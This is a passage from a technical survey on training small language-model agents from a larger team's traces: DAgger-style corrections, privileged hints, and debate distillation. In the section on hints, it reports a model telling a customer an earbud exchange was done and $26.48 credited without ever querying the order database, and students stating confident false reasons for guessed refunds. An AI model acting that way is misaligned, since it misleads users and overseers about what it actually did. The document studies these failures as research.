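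Another experiment measured how much of the supervisor's help remained after training. When the supervisor corrected the three small untrained students live, replacing each wrong action before it took effect, they succeeded 67% to 78% of the time on τ²-Bench and 80% to 81% on WebShop. After training, the students working alone closed 33% to 52% of the gap between their untrained and supervised scores on τ²-Bench, and 54% to 61% on WebShop. No training could close all of the remaining gap, because the live supervisor could see information about each test task's solution.

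These experiments used fairly small students and only two environments. On τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 31B also played the customer and judged some of the results, so one model's preferences affected both the training data and the test. The training data came from a supervisor that only annotated finished runs, whereas a team's supervisor intervenes while the worker is still acting.

### Why it matters whose mistake it was

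The mistakes corrected in CAFT are all the student's own, but in the airline trace the worker may be a different model from the student. A student that reliably checks the fare class but often opens the wrong booking would learn little from the supervisor's objection about the fare class, because it doesn't make that mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed the standard remedy, which they called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. They tested it on a racing game, on Super Mario Bros. and on handwriting recognition. In its simplest form, it works like this:

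1. Train a student on the teacher's runs.
2. Let the student act, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new student on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

After several rounds, the developer keeps the student that does best on separate validation runs. The teacher supplies the actions, as in ordinary imitation, but the student determines which situations the teacher responds to.

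The mathematical argument for DAgger concerns how mistakes accumulate. Suppose a task has *T* steps and the student errs with probability ε in situations from the teacher's runs. An error may lead to a situation the student has never seen, where in the worst case it errs on every remaining step. If *J* is the expected total cost, with each mistake costing at most 1, plain imitation guarantees only that

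$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\epsilon$$

DAgger measures the error rate in situations from the students' own runs instead. Writing this rate as ε′, and leaving out a constant, the guarantee becomes

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + u\,T\epsilon'$$

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the first bound allows 4 extra mistakes and the second allows 0.2 times *u*. If the teacher can recover from any error at a cost of 2, the second bound is 0.4.

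The advantage depends on whether the agent can recover from a mistake. When one action can ruin the rest of the task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the second bound is no better than the first. The student may also err more often in its own, messier situations than in the teacher's, so ε′ may exceed ε. DAgger should therefore help most with mistakes an agent can undo, such as searching in the wrong file, and least with those it can't, such as sending the refund.

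### DAgger for language agents

The original procedure is awkward to use with language agents. Lauffer, in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, gives two reasons. If the teacher supplies only one action at a time, it never produces a complete run that can be checked against a task's tests. Querying the teacher at every step also takes a lot of computation, because it has to process the student's whole history afresh.

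Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, avoid both problems by switching models once per run. The student starts fixing a software bug, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 the teacher takes over and finishes the task. Nobody tells the teacher that another model wrote the earlier steps. In one example, the student fails to find a bug in 29 turns, then the teacher finds it, writes a fix and tests it. The researchers keep the runs that pass the tests, and the student trains only on the teacher's part.

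The comparison on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, held the amount of data almost constant. A 32B student already trained on 2,000 traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 31.2% of the bugs. With 3,000 more Claude traces, it fixed 36.0%. With 2,000 Claude traces and 961 runs that Claude had taken over from the student, it fixed 40.0%, or 20 more bugs than with the 3,000 Claude traces. Lauffer and colleagues report relative gains over plain imitation of 14% for a 7B student and 13% for the 32B one.

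Training on runs that the student completed by itself made little difference to the 7B student and severely lowered the 32B student's score, even when those runs passed all the tests. The student needs the teacher's actions as well as situations it reached itself. In some shared runs, the student read the same file over and over before the run succeeded. Removing the 3.6% of runs with such loops raised the 32B student's score from 36.4% to 40.0%.

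It isn't clear when the teacher should take over. Students trained on runs where the teacher took over at turns 0 to 6, 7 to 15 and 16 to 30 scored 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% respectively, and these scores are too close to rank with only 500 bugs. Lauffer and colleagues found that the student's runs diverged further from the teacher's over time, most sharply between turns 10 and 30. A late takeover therefore produces contexts that the teacher's own traces are unlikely to contain, but it leaves fewer turns to train on.

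*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original method. At each turn, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act, and the student's share of turns grows over successive rounds. The teacher writes the action it would take at every turn, even when the student acts, and the student trains on the teacher's actions. The early rounds contain mostly teacher actions because a weak student working alone gets stuck before reaching any situation worth correcting.

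Their 4B student fixed 11.2% of the bugs before training, 22.9% after training on the teacher's traces and 27.3% after this version of DAgger. For an 8B student, the figures were 7.7%, 23.4% and 29.8%. Letting the student begin and the teacher finish, much as Lauffer and colleagues do, gave 24.5% for the 4B student and 27.3% for the 8B. The differences between methods are only a few points, and one standard error is about two, but DAgger scored highest at both sizes.

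Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured how far the 4B student's word choices differed from the teacher's in contexts the student had reached. Training on teacher traces first reduced this divergence from 0.27 to 0.10, but it rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. The theory predicts this, since a student that trains only in the teacher's contexts can keep improving there while getting worse in its own.

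### Correcting only the first mistake

A teacher can also intervene much less. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the student completes a task, then the teacher looks for the earliest error and replaces only that step. The student continues from there by itself. If it fails again, the teacher corrects the next error, up to five times. Only runs that end in the right answer become training data, which also checks that the corrections were reasonable.

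Most tasks that needed help took a single correction, which used about 800 tokens for a mathematics problem and 1,260 for a search question. The student wrote most of the finished trace, so nearly all of it should be easy for the student to learn. The trace doesn't contain the mistake or a reason for the correction, so it is closer to the corrected-action examples in CAFT's comparison than to full CAFT.

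With a 72B teacher, a 7B student averaged 43.0 over eight sets of mathematics and factual questions after copying the teacher's traces, and 46.1 after training on the corrected runs. Reinforcement learning then raised the 46.1 to 52.3, slightly above the teacher's 51.1. Copying the teacher followed by ordinary reinforcement learning gave 48.2, so the corrections seem to add three or four points with or without reinforcement learning.

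Reinforcement learning used the corrections in two ways. Each attempt started just before the student's original error, so the student practised the difficult part without redoing the earlier steps. An attempt that reached the wrong final answer received a partial reward of 0.5 if it reproduced the teacher's correction, or 0.1 if it only avoided the original error and used the right format. Removing the partial rewards lowered the average to 49.7, and starting from the beginning of each task lowered it to 48.4.

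These experiments suggest using the future student as the worker when collecting traces from a team of agents, so that the supervisor objects to mistakes the student actually makes. With a weaker worker, fewer runs will pass the final check, but the ones that do should contain more relevant corrections.

### The case for plain teacher traces

Corrections improve the student, but usually by less than imitation does. In the experiments by Li, Qiang and colleagues, ordinary teacher traces accounted for more than 70% of the total improvement at both model sizes. A developer with an archive of a strong team's runs can get that part of the improvement without running the student, whereas every variant of DAgger needs a working environment and a teacher available to respond.

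Corrections also rarely work without teacher traces. Lyu and colleagues used a fifth of their data to teach the student the basic routine by imitation before it attempted anything. Lauffer and colleagues started from students already trained on thousands of Claude traces, and their best mixture had twice as many plain traces as corrected ones. Zeng and colleagues found that a mix beat either kind of data alone for their two small Gemma students on τ²-Bench. The exceptions are Nemotron, and WebShop, where teacher traces were harmful.

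It may not matter whose mistake a critique is about. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, used critiques written by GPT-4o to train models to criticise existing answers to 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. At test time, the models simply answered new questions. Qwen2.5-Math 7B averaged 57.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4% after training on GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions. Two other 7B models gained 3.5 and 10.4 points over their best results from ordinary fine-tuning.

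This supports the idea that explaining errors improves a model's first attempt, as in CAFT. The critiques' advantage over the answers was not due only to their greater length, since a version with shorter critiques still scored 55.2%. When Wang and colleagues replaced other models' answers with Qwen2.5-Math's own, the average fell slightly, from 57.1% to 55.1%. Most of that drop came from one of the six tests, so the source of the mistakes seems to have made little difference.

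The likely explanation is that these tasks have only one turn, so the model never has to continue from an environment that its earlier actions have changed, which is the situation DAgger addresses. A student can still learn algebra from a critique of someone else's work, but in a 40-turn task, a critique of someone else's action may concern a situation the student never reaches. Nobody has yet run CAFT with critiques of another agent's mistakes, so it is unknown how much the student's own mistakes contribute to its results.

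### Learning the form of correction without the ability

In earlier work, training on corrections often taught models to imitate the act of correcting without fixing their mistakes. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer mathematics problems and then revise its answers without being told whether they were right. The researchers fine-tuned the model on four sets of corrections built from its own answers. The last two columns give shares of all problems.

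| Training data | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful revisions, plus right answers left right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same pairs, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

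With the best of these, the model gained 1.8 points between the first attempt and the second, whereas before training it lost 11.2. Nearly all of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model corrected about 10% of its wrong answers before training and 11% after. With right answers added to the pairs, it stopped changing its answers at all. A developer who adds approved drafts to prevent needless corrections could likewise end up with a student that approves everything.

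Kumar and colleagues also tracked how well the model corrected first attempts as training went on. It kept getting better at correcting a fixed set of attempts from the original model, but got worse at correcting its own new ones. The training data corrected mistakes the model made before training, and training changed which mistakes it made. This is another reason to collect fresh runs between rounds, as DAgger does.

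They solved this with reinforcement learning on the model's current attempts. The first stage rewarded good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, so that the model could not succeed just by answering better the first time. The second stage rewarded both attempts, with a bonus for improving between them. This raised the change from first to second attempt by 15.6 points over the original model, so that revision produced a net gain of about 4.4 points. They named the method SCoRe, and Lyu and colleagues later used the same name for an unrelated method.

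Later work found a benefit in the pattern that Kumar and colleagues had treated as a failure. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) took mathematics solutions in which a model reaches an answer and then keeps checking it. They cut the solutions off after the first to the sixth appearance of an answer and trained student models on equal amounts of text from each set. Models trained on the longest solutions scored about four points higher than those trained on the shortest. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from changing an answer afterwards.

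This training lowered the student's error rate but hardly changed the share of errors it repairs. CAFT's improvement also appears when nobody flags a mistake, and its students needed fewer corrections per run when the supervisor was watching, which again points to a lower error rate. Corrections can therefore be worth training on even if the student never becomes good at correcting itself. The evidence from Kang, Deng and colleagues is limited, however, because they selected solutions in which the right answer appears more than six times. Most of the checking therefore confirmed an answer that was already right, and the students saw few real repairs.

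*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a more hopeful account of *r*. Tsui put the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and tested 14 models that had not been trained to reason at length. On average, their success rate at fixing the error was 64.5% lower when it was in their own answer than when it was in the user's message. The models evidently knew enough to fix these errors but didn't apply that knowledge to their own text.

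Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of correction reduced this gap by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no training, reduced it by 89%. In such cases, a student that learns only the form of correction may also gain the ability to correct errors, because the form prompts it to use what it already knows.

However, Tsui had planted those errors or taken them from other models. When models were given errors they had made naturally and failed to correct, presented as a user's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Correction traces may help a student model handling airline tasks if it has learned that fare classes matter but overlooks one. If it hasn't learned that they matter, it also has to learn the rule or learn to look it up.

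## Removing what only the supervisor knew

When a supervisor gives the worker a fact that the student won't have, deleting the supervisor's message leaves a correct action with no visible reason. In the airline trace, the supervisor remarks that basic fares are not refundable, and the worker confirms this with a lookup. If the worker had simply trusted the supervisor and offered travel credit, the converted example would contain the request, the booking record and the offer, but no reason for the offer. A student trained on it would learn to offer credit without checking.

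Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, call information privileged if the student will not normally receive it once deployed. This includes fare rules, reference solutions, private account notes and scoring criteria. Supervisors with such information catch more mistakes, so developers want to use it while they collect traces. However, it is difficult to keep actions that depend on it out of the training data.

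### What the student learns when a fact is missing

Let *x* be the context the student can read, *z* the hidden fact and *a* the action. The team chooses its action knowing both *x* and *z*, but the training examples contain only *x* and *a*. For a given context, the average SFT loss is smallest when the student gives each action the same probability as its frequency in the data. That frequency is

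$$p_\theta(a \mid x) = \sum_z p(a \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)$$

The student therefore learns an average of what the team does under each possible fact, weighted by how often that fact holds.

Suppose the booking record doesn't show which of four fare rules applies. The supervisor knows which one does, so the team always responds correctly.

| Fare rule | Share of bookings | Right response |
|---|---|---|
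| Not refundable | 0.7 | Travel credit |
| Fully refundable | 0.1 | Full refund |
| Refundable for a fee | 0.1 | Refund minus the fee |
| Changes only | 0.1 | A different flight |

A student that samples its response from the learned probabilities is right with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. A student that always picks the most likely response offers everyone credit and is right 70% of the time. A student that looks up the rule is nearly always right.

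More examples of the same kind don't help, because the answer isn't in the context. The average loss for this decision can't fall below 0.94 on new customers. If the context included the rule, the loss could approach zero. A large model can get below 0.94 on its training data by memorising individual customers, but this doesn't help it with new ones.

Adding some traces with a lookup may not fix the problem either. If the worker looks up the rule in 40% of the traces and relies on the supervisor in the rest, a student that samples its actions is right 71% of the time. A student that takes the most likely action always offers credit, because that has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the lookup has a probability of 0.40. It is still right only 70% of the time.

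### Treating a guess as knowledge

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a further problem with imitating an expert who knows more than the imitator. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, but not told beforehand where the prize is, learns to pick each box half the time, which is reasonable. But in every record, the box the expert opened contained the prize, so once the model has picked a box, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

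Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. The expert's action is evidence about the hidden fact, and the model treats its own action as the same kind of evidence. If *z* is the location of the prize, the model relies on *P*(*z* | *a*), which is 1 for the box it picked. It should rely on

$$P(z \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where "do" marks an action chosen without knowledge of *z*, which says nothing about where the prize is.

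In the fare example, a student that samples a full refund will then write that the fare is refundable, because that statement accompanied every full refund in its training data. It will sound equally sure of all its responses and be right in 52% of them. Anyone who reads the log will find a stated reason for each refund, which makes the guesses hard to spot.

The problem disappears if the context identifies the hidden fact, for instance through a code in the booking record. Ortega and colleagues also show that supervised training can correct it with counterfactual error signals, which roughly means asking what the expert would have done in the student's place. DAgger works similarly, by querying a teacher in situations the student reached. However, a supervisor that already knows the fare rule doesn't need to look it up, so it will correct a hasty refund to an offer of credit, and the student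 still never sees anyone look for information.

### How models use hints

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, trained one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher had a hint in its instructions. The hints came from successful runs by DeepSeek V3.1 and consisted of its tool calls with their arguments, the tool names alone, or a summary written by the model being trained.

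A simple detector searched the model's messages for words such as "hint", "secret" and "privileged information". While the model trained with hints, the share of runs containing one of these words rose for all three kinds of hint. When Penaloza and colleagues tested an 8B student without hints, the share showed no meaningful increase over 300 training steps, so the student had not learned to mention hints. But the detector cannot catch a student that uses a remembered fact without saying where it came from, for example by writing "This fare is not refundable" before looking anything up.

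With this training, the 8B student scored 31.1% on the retail tasks of τ-Bench, an earlier version of the customer-service test τ²-Bench, compared with 23.9% after reinforcement learning without hints. Part of the training was a penalty on the difference between what the teacher writes and what the student would write in the same context. When the teacher is certain of its action, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the student's probability for that action. In the fare example, it is 0.36 when the teacher offers credit and 2.3 when it gives a full refund based on a hidden rule. The penalty therefore discourages the actions that the student is least able to justify. It helped produce the best score in 17 of the 21 configurations that Penaloza and colleagues compared.

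*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) examines how models behave when their context includes a hint containing another agent's actions, tool results and reasoning for the same customer-service task. The models had not yet trained on the hints, so the results describe a hinted teacher, not a student after training. With the hint, a 4B reasoning model made no tool calls in 130 of its runs (33%). In 116 of those, it quoted an order number or a price from the hint.

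In one run, a customer asked to exchange a pair of earbuds. The model replied that the exchange was complete and that $26.48 had been credited to the customer's gift card, but it had never accessed the order database. When the hint left out the other agent's reasoning, the share of runs without a tool call fell to 0.7%. In simulated household tasks, models with long hints often started with the last action of the hinted solution, such as putting down an object they had not picked up.

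A developer who gives a worker hints in order to collect more successful traces can end up with many runs like the earbud exchange. A check of the database would reject them, but a judge that reads only the conversation might accept them.

Zou and colleagues also tested trained students, using a version of the household simulator in which finishing a task reveals a passcode. They scored only the passcode. With the passcode in its context, the untrained model succeeded 98.1% of the time. Training with the passcode as the hint did not improve the student. Training with a full solution worked equally well whether the passcode at the end was right or wrong. When the hint paired the right passcode with the solution to a different task, the trained student's score fell by nearly half, to 45.0%.

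This fits the formula, because the passcode differs from task to task and averaging over it leaves nothing to learn, while the procedure for finding it stays much the same. However, these students trained on runs they had written themselves, and the hint affected only the teacher's assessment of each token. In a converted trace, the passcode would be part of the target, so SFT would train the student to write passcodes it had never read.

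### Keeping only the public reasoning

The most direct remedy is to keep the hidden fact out of the training text. *Agentic-Ideation* does this for its research-ideas agent by discarding the controller's private thoughts and keeping the public ones. The team of agents starts from a published paper's reference list and works towards that paper's main idea, which the controller can read throughout. In its private thoughts, the controller compares the work so far with the idea and picks the tool most likely to close the gap. It then writes a public thought that justifies the same choice from the history alone. Only runs that arrive at the paper's idea become training data.

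According to *Agentic-Ideation*, this made collecting good traces more than ten times as efficient as generating runs without the idea and discarding the failures. The trained 8B student's proposals scored 11.91% higher overall than those of the best competing system. This result compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the two separate thoughts contributed.

The hidden idea still shapes the actions, because *p*(*a* | *x*, *z*) in the formula stays the same whatever explanation accompanies them. If the controller searches for an obscure method because the target idea uses it, adding a plausible public reason doesn't make it easier for the student to think of that search from the reference list. In the airline example, opening an offer of credit with "credit is the usual solution in these cases" makes it read well, but the student is still guessing.

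### Adding the step that reveals the fact

A better remedy is to put the hidden fact into the context through an action the student could have taken. In the airline example, the converter inserts the fare-rule lookup before the offer, runs it and includes the result. This adds 120 tokens to the trace, 40 of which are training targets. With the rule in the context, only one term of the average remains, and the reason for the offer is visible.

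This works only if the student has a tool that supplies the fact. Otherwise, the example can show the student asking the customer or passing the case to a person. A rule that rarely changes can also go into the student's standing instructions, as long as they include it both in training and in use.

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) turns this into a full procedure for agents that fix software bugs. Its privileged information is the fix that a human developer wrote for each bug. Training on a trace written with the fix in view would teach the student to make edits that nothing in the trace justifies. The procedure therefore breaks the fix down into the facts and intermediate results that somebody would need to find it, and then builds a trace that reaches them in a sensible order:

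1. One model proposes the facts that lead to the fix, each with the action that would reveal it, such as reading a certain file or running a test. Another model removes any whose action would make sense only to somebody who already knew the fix. A typical bug has 18 of these facts and intermediate results.
2. A teacher that cannot see the fix writes several possible continuations of ten steps each.
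3. The procedure may change one step in a continuation, to steer it towards a fact that is now within reach. The teacher then rewrites the steps that follow, still without seeing the fix.
4. A program checks that every file and function named in the changed step has already appeared in a tool result. A model then judges whether the earlier results support the step's reasoning.
5. The shortest continuation that makes enough progress wins. The procedure adds its first half to the trace and returns to step 2. At the end, it discards the trace if the finished fix fails the project's tests.

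The checks in step 4 are necessary because the list of facts nearly reveals the fix. Another model's success rate rose from about a third to over 94% when it could read the list.

On SWE-bench Verified, a 32B student trained on these traces fixed 50.4% of the bugs, while one trained on the same teacher's ordinary successful runs fixed 39.6%. Its runs also cost about 15% less. When the number of traces was held equal, it fixed 42.4%, a gain of 2.8 points that could be partly chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on additional bugs. Without help, the teacher had produced no passing fix for 70% of the training tasks, and privileged information made some of these usable.

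The study also measured the effect of leakage by removing the checks in step 4. The 32B student then fixed 43.2% of the bugs, losing two thirds of the gain. A 14B student dropped 8.2 points to about 35%, roughly where it would have been if nobody had used the human fixes. *From Patches to Trajectories* attributes the drop to students copying the unjustified leaps in the unchecked traces.

### Taking the hint away and trying again

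Developers can also use a hint only to check that a task is solvable. They then remove the hint, have the worker try again and keep the successful runs. This would suit the tasks that the satellite-data teacher in *RS-Claw-Evolution* could solve only with hints. No text in the new runs can come from the hint, but the worker may fail again without it, so the method yields less data on the hardest tasks.

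The filter also keeps lucky guesses. Suppose a worker without the hint looks up the fare rule in 40% of its runs and guesses in the other 60%. All the lookups succeed and, with the odds in the table, so do 52% of the guesses. The filter therefore removes only 48% of the guesses, and the rest make up 44% of the runs that pass. A developer who wants to exclude those has to check that the worker looked up the rule as well as that the outcome was right.

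A developer can test whether an action still depends on a hidden fact by changing the fact. The developer edits the fare rule in the supervisor's notes, leaves the tools alone and repeats the run several times. If the worker's responses change while its tool results stay the same, the responses depend on something the student won't have. This test uses extra computation, but it can catch a dependence that doesn't show in the wording of the trace.

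### Using the expert's trace only to guide training

The worker can also act without privileged information from the beginning, with the expert's trace affecting only how training adjusts the model. Du, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, do this for agents that make several tool calls in a row. The student attempts each task several times with nothing but the prompt and the tools, exactly as it will in use, and each attempt earns a reward. The expert's trace, without its final answer, then enters training in two ways:

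- The software calculates how probable the student's own actions are with the expert's trace in the context, and uses these probabilities when it reinforces the better attempts. The rewards still come from the attempts made without the trace.
- The student also trains directly on parts of the expert's trace. At first these include its reasoning and its tool calls. As training goes on, the reasoning targets get shorter until none remain, and the tool calls count for less.

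For a random share of the tasks, training ignores the expert's trace altogether, so that the model doesn't come to rely on it.

In the airline example, reinforcement learning would make the student more likely to look the rule up, provided it sometimes tries to, because an attempt with a lookup nearly always succeeds and a guess succeeds about half the time. Imitation wouldn't favour the lookup, because the informed expert's offer of credit is always right. PACT's direct training on the expert's tool calls could still teach the student to guess if the expert relied on something the student can't see, so the traces still need to be checked.

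A 4B student trained with PACT averaged 35.8% over three sets of tool-use tasks, compared with 32.7% for the best competing method, which used reinforcement learning. The untrained model scored 25.9%, and SFT on expert traces lowered this to 22.7%. A 1.7B student showed the same pattern, scoring 17.6% before training, 16.4% after SFT and 23.1% after PACT. SFT may have lowered scores because students copied steps they couldn't justify, but Du and colleagues attribute the drop to SFT tying the model to one solution when several would work. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

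### What the supervisor's knowledge is worth

Removing privileged information from the whole process would be a mistake, because supervisors give better feedback with it. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments on critiques, the supervisor could read the reference actions, the customer's scenario and the scoring criteria. Without this information, the students scored an average of 7.5 points lower on τ²-Bench, though the loss varied widely between them.

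| Student | Untrained | Critiques without the information | Critiques with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 34.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 44.7% | 52.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 57.7% | 60.3% |

More than half of the improvement in the two Gemma students depended on the supervisor's privileged information, but only about a fifth of Nemotron's did. Detailed instructions about what counts as a mistake mattered less. When the supervisor had that information, replacing the instructions with a minimal prompt lowered the Gemma students' scores by 6.5 and 2.1 points and barely changed Nemotron's.

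A supervisor can use what it knows to find a mistake without putting that knowledge into the training text. "I drafted a refund without checking the fare class" refers only to things in the student's context, even if the supervisor noticed the mistake because it knew the right answer. "I should have offered credit, because this is a basic fare" reveals the hidden fact. For the online shopping tasks, Zeng and colleagues told the supervisor to write only what the agent could know from the screen.

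Information that only the supervisor had is harder to keep out of corrected actions than out of critiques. A supervisor that has read the reference solution may write a tool call containing a booking number that the student has not looked up. This might be one reason critiques helped the students more than corrected actions did, although the experiment can't confirm it.

### Lost expressions of doubt

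Even a trace with no hidden facts can differ from what an uninformed model would write, because a model that knows the answer expresses less doubt. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured this on 100 difficult mathematics problems. They gave a 7B reasoning model different amounts of help and counted ten words that tend to signal uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". The last column, calculated from their figures, adjusts for response length.

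| Help in the context | Average score | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Responses written with the full solution in view were a seventh as long and used doubt words a third as often. Kim, Luo and colleagues then trained the model on either 800 correct responses written without help or 800 written with the full solution. On the AIME 2024 competition, the model scored 54.8% before training, 51.0% after training on responses written without help, and 20.2% after training on those written with the solution. On the easier MATH500, the three scores were 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5%.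 Every training response was correct, so a filter on the final answer would have kept them all.

The informed responses were also much shorter, so learning to reason less, as well as learning to doubt less, may have hurt the student. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of doubt. It told models with no privileged information to solve problems without expressing any uncertainty, then trained each model on 800 of its own correct solutions. A 32B reasoning model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 80.0% to 43.3% (24 problems to 13), and a 7B model's fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. The instruction may have shortened the reasoning too, but the result supports the view that phrases like "wait" help a model notice when it is going wrong.

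Training on the student's own attempts doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. When a teacher with the full solution assessed each token of the student's attempts, the 7B model's AIME 2024 score dropped by about 40%, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. But on chemistry questions, the same kind of training made responses shorter and quickly improved them. Kim, Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of tasks, because a confident style works when the training tasks cover what the model will meet later but does harm when new problems require it to explore and change course.

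Agents show signs of the same effect. Zou and colleagues trained models with hints that contained another agent's actions and tool results. On retail customer service, this lowered a 4B reasoning model's score from 62.6% to 46.9% but raised the score of a 4B model without extended reasoning from 36.7% to 44.5%. The researchers suggest that the hints interfered with reasoning that already worked, though they did not count expressions of doubt.

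Agents often look things up because they are unsure. In the airline example, the sentence most likely to be lost is "I should check whether this fare is refundable". A model that rewrites the trace after reading all of it already knows the answer, so it may well leave that sentence out, even if it keeps the lookup. A developer can instead have the sentence written by a model that has read only the request and the booking record, and so has a real reason to check.

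## How much of the team's performance reaches the student

Two numbers describe how well a team's performance reaches a student. One is the share of the gap between the untrained student and the team that training closes:

$$R = \frac{S_1 - S_0}{T - S_0}$$

Here *S*₀ is the student's score before training, *S*₁ is its score afterwards, and *T* is the team's score. The other number is the team's contribution, which is how much better the student does after training on the team's traces than after training on the traces of one agent working alone.

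Suppose an untrained student handles 60 of 100 refund requests correctly, the airline team handles 90, and training on the team's traces brings the student to 75. The student has closed half the gap with the team. If a single agent's traces would have brought it to 73, only 2 of the 15 extra requests are due to the team. Several studies report enough to work out how much of the gap the student closed, but hardly any report how much of the gain is due to the team.

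### Distilling a debate

Luo and colleagues ran the broadest test, with 120 combinations of teacher, student, training data and method. In their system, AgentArk, five copies of one model debate each question for up to three rounds, without a supervisor. The largest teacher has 32 billion parameters, and the students have 0.6 to 8 billion. The training questions cover mathematics and medical exams, and none requires tools.

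Another model then checks the final answers and drops any question that fewer than two agents got right. Luo and colleagues write that they favour corrective traces, in which an agent starts out wrong and changes its answer after criticism. But the filters they describe check only that the answers are right and that the solutions differ, so a trace can pass without a correction. In the one debate they print in full, all five agents reach the right answer straight away. The counts are also odd, because there are six traces per question for every teacher and every dataset, and all 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, remain after a filter that should have removed some. It is therefore unknown how many of the two million traces contain a correction.

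The students learn from these traces in one of three ways:

- SFT on raw traces trains the student to write an agent's reasoning followed by the answer.
- SFT on rewritten solutions uses a larger model to extract up to three correct solutions from each debate, chosen to differ in method. The student trains on all of them.
- Reinforcement learning with step rewards first trains a reward model to score each step of a solution. The student then writes its own solutions, and training reinforces the ones that score well.

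The reward model learns by comparison. For a step *r*⁺ from a good solution and competing steps *r*⁻ from other agents, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(r^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(r^+)/\tau} + \sum_{r^-} e^{s(r^-)/\tau}}$$

where *s* is the score, between 0 and 1, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates the steps. In the airline example, it would learn to score the fare lookup above the hasty refund. The student then makes several attempts at each question, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If four attempts score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely, and leaves the other two roughly alone.

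### What the students gained

AgentArk improved a single model by 4.8% on average, which left it slightly below multi-agent debate. The gain averaged 4% to 6% on the kind of task the student had trained on and 1% to 3% on other kinds. Luo and colleagues give no error bars, because repeating the experiments would have cost too much.

The results behind these averages vary widely. The table shows percentage accuracy for students trained and tested on the same kind of question, with the 32B model as the teacher. MedMCQA is a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The "answers only" column is a baseline in which the student trained on the dataset's own answers, with no reasoning and no team.

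| Test | Student | Untrained | Answers only | Raw traces | Rewritten solutions | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3 8B | 88.2 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 75.3 | 63.6 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 7B | 51.1 | 56.6 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 63.1 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3 1.7B | 69.1 | 59.6 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3 0.6B | 41.9 | 37.9 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 42.8 |
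| MedMCQA | Qwen3 8B | 59.7 | 63.0 | 59.7 | 58.7 | 63.1 |
| MedMCQA | Llama 3 8B | 56.9 | 60.4 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 60.8 |
| MedMCQA | Gemma 7B | 49.3 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 50.8 |
| MedMCQA | Qwen3 1.7B | 42.3 | 49.5 | 43.7 | 42.5 | 44.5 |
| MedMCQA | Qwen3 0.6B | 32.2 | 38.9 | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.4 |

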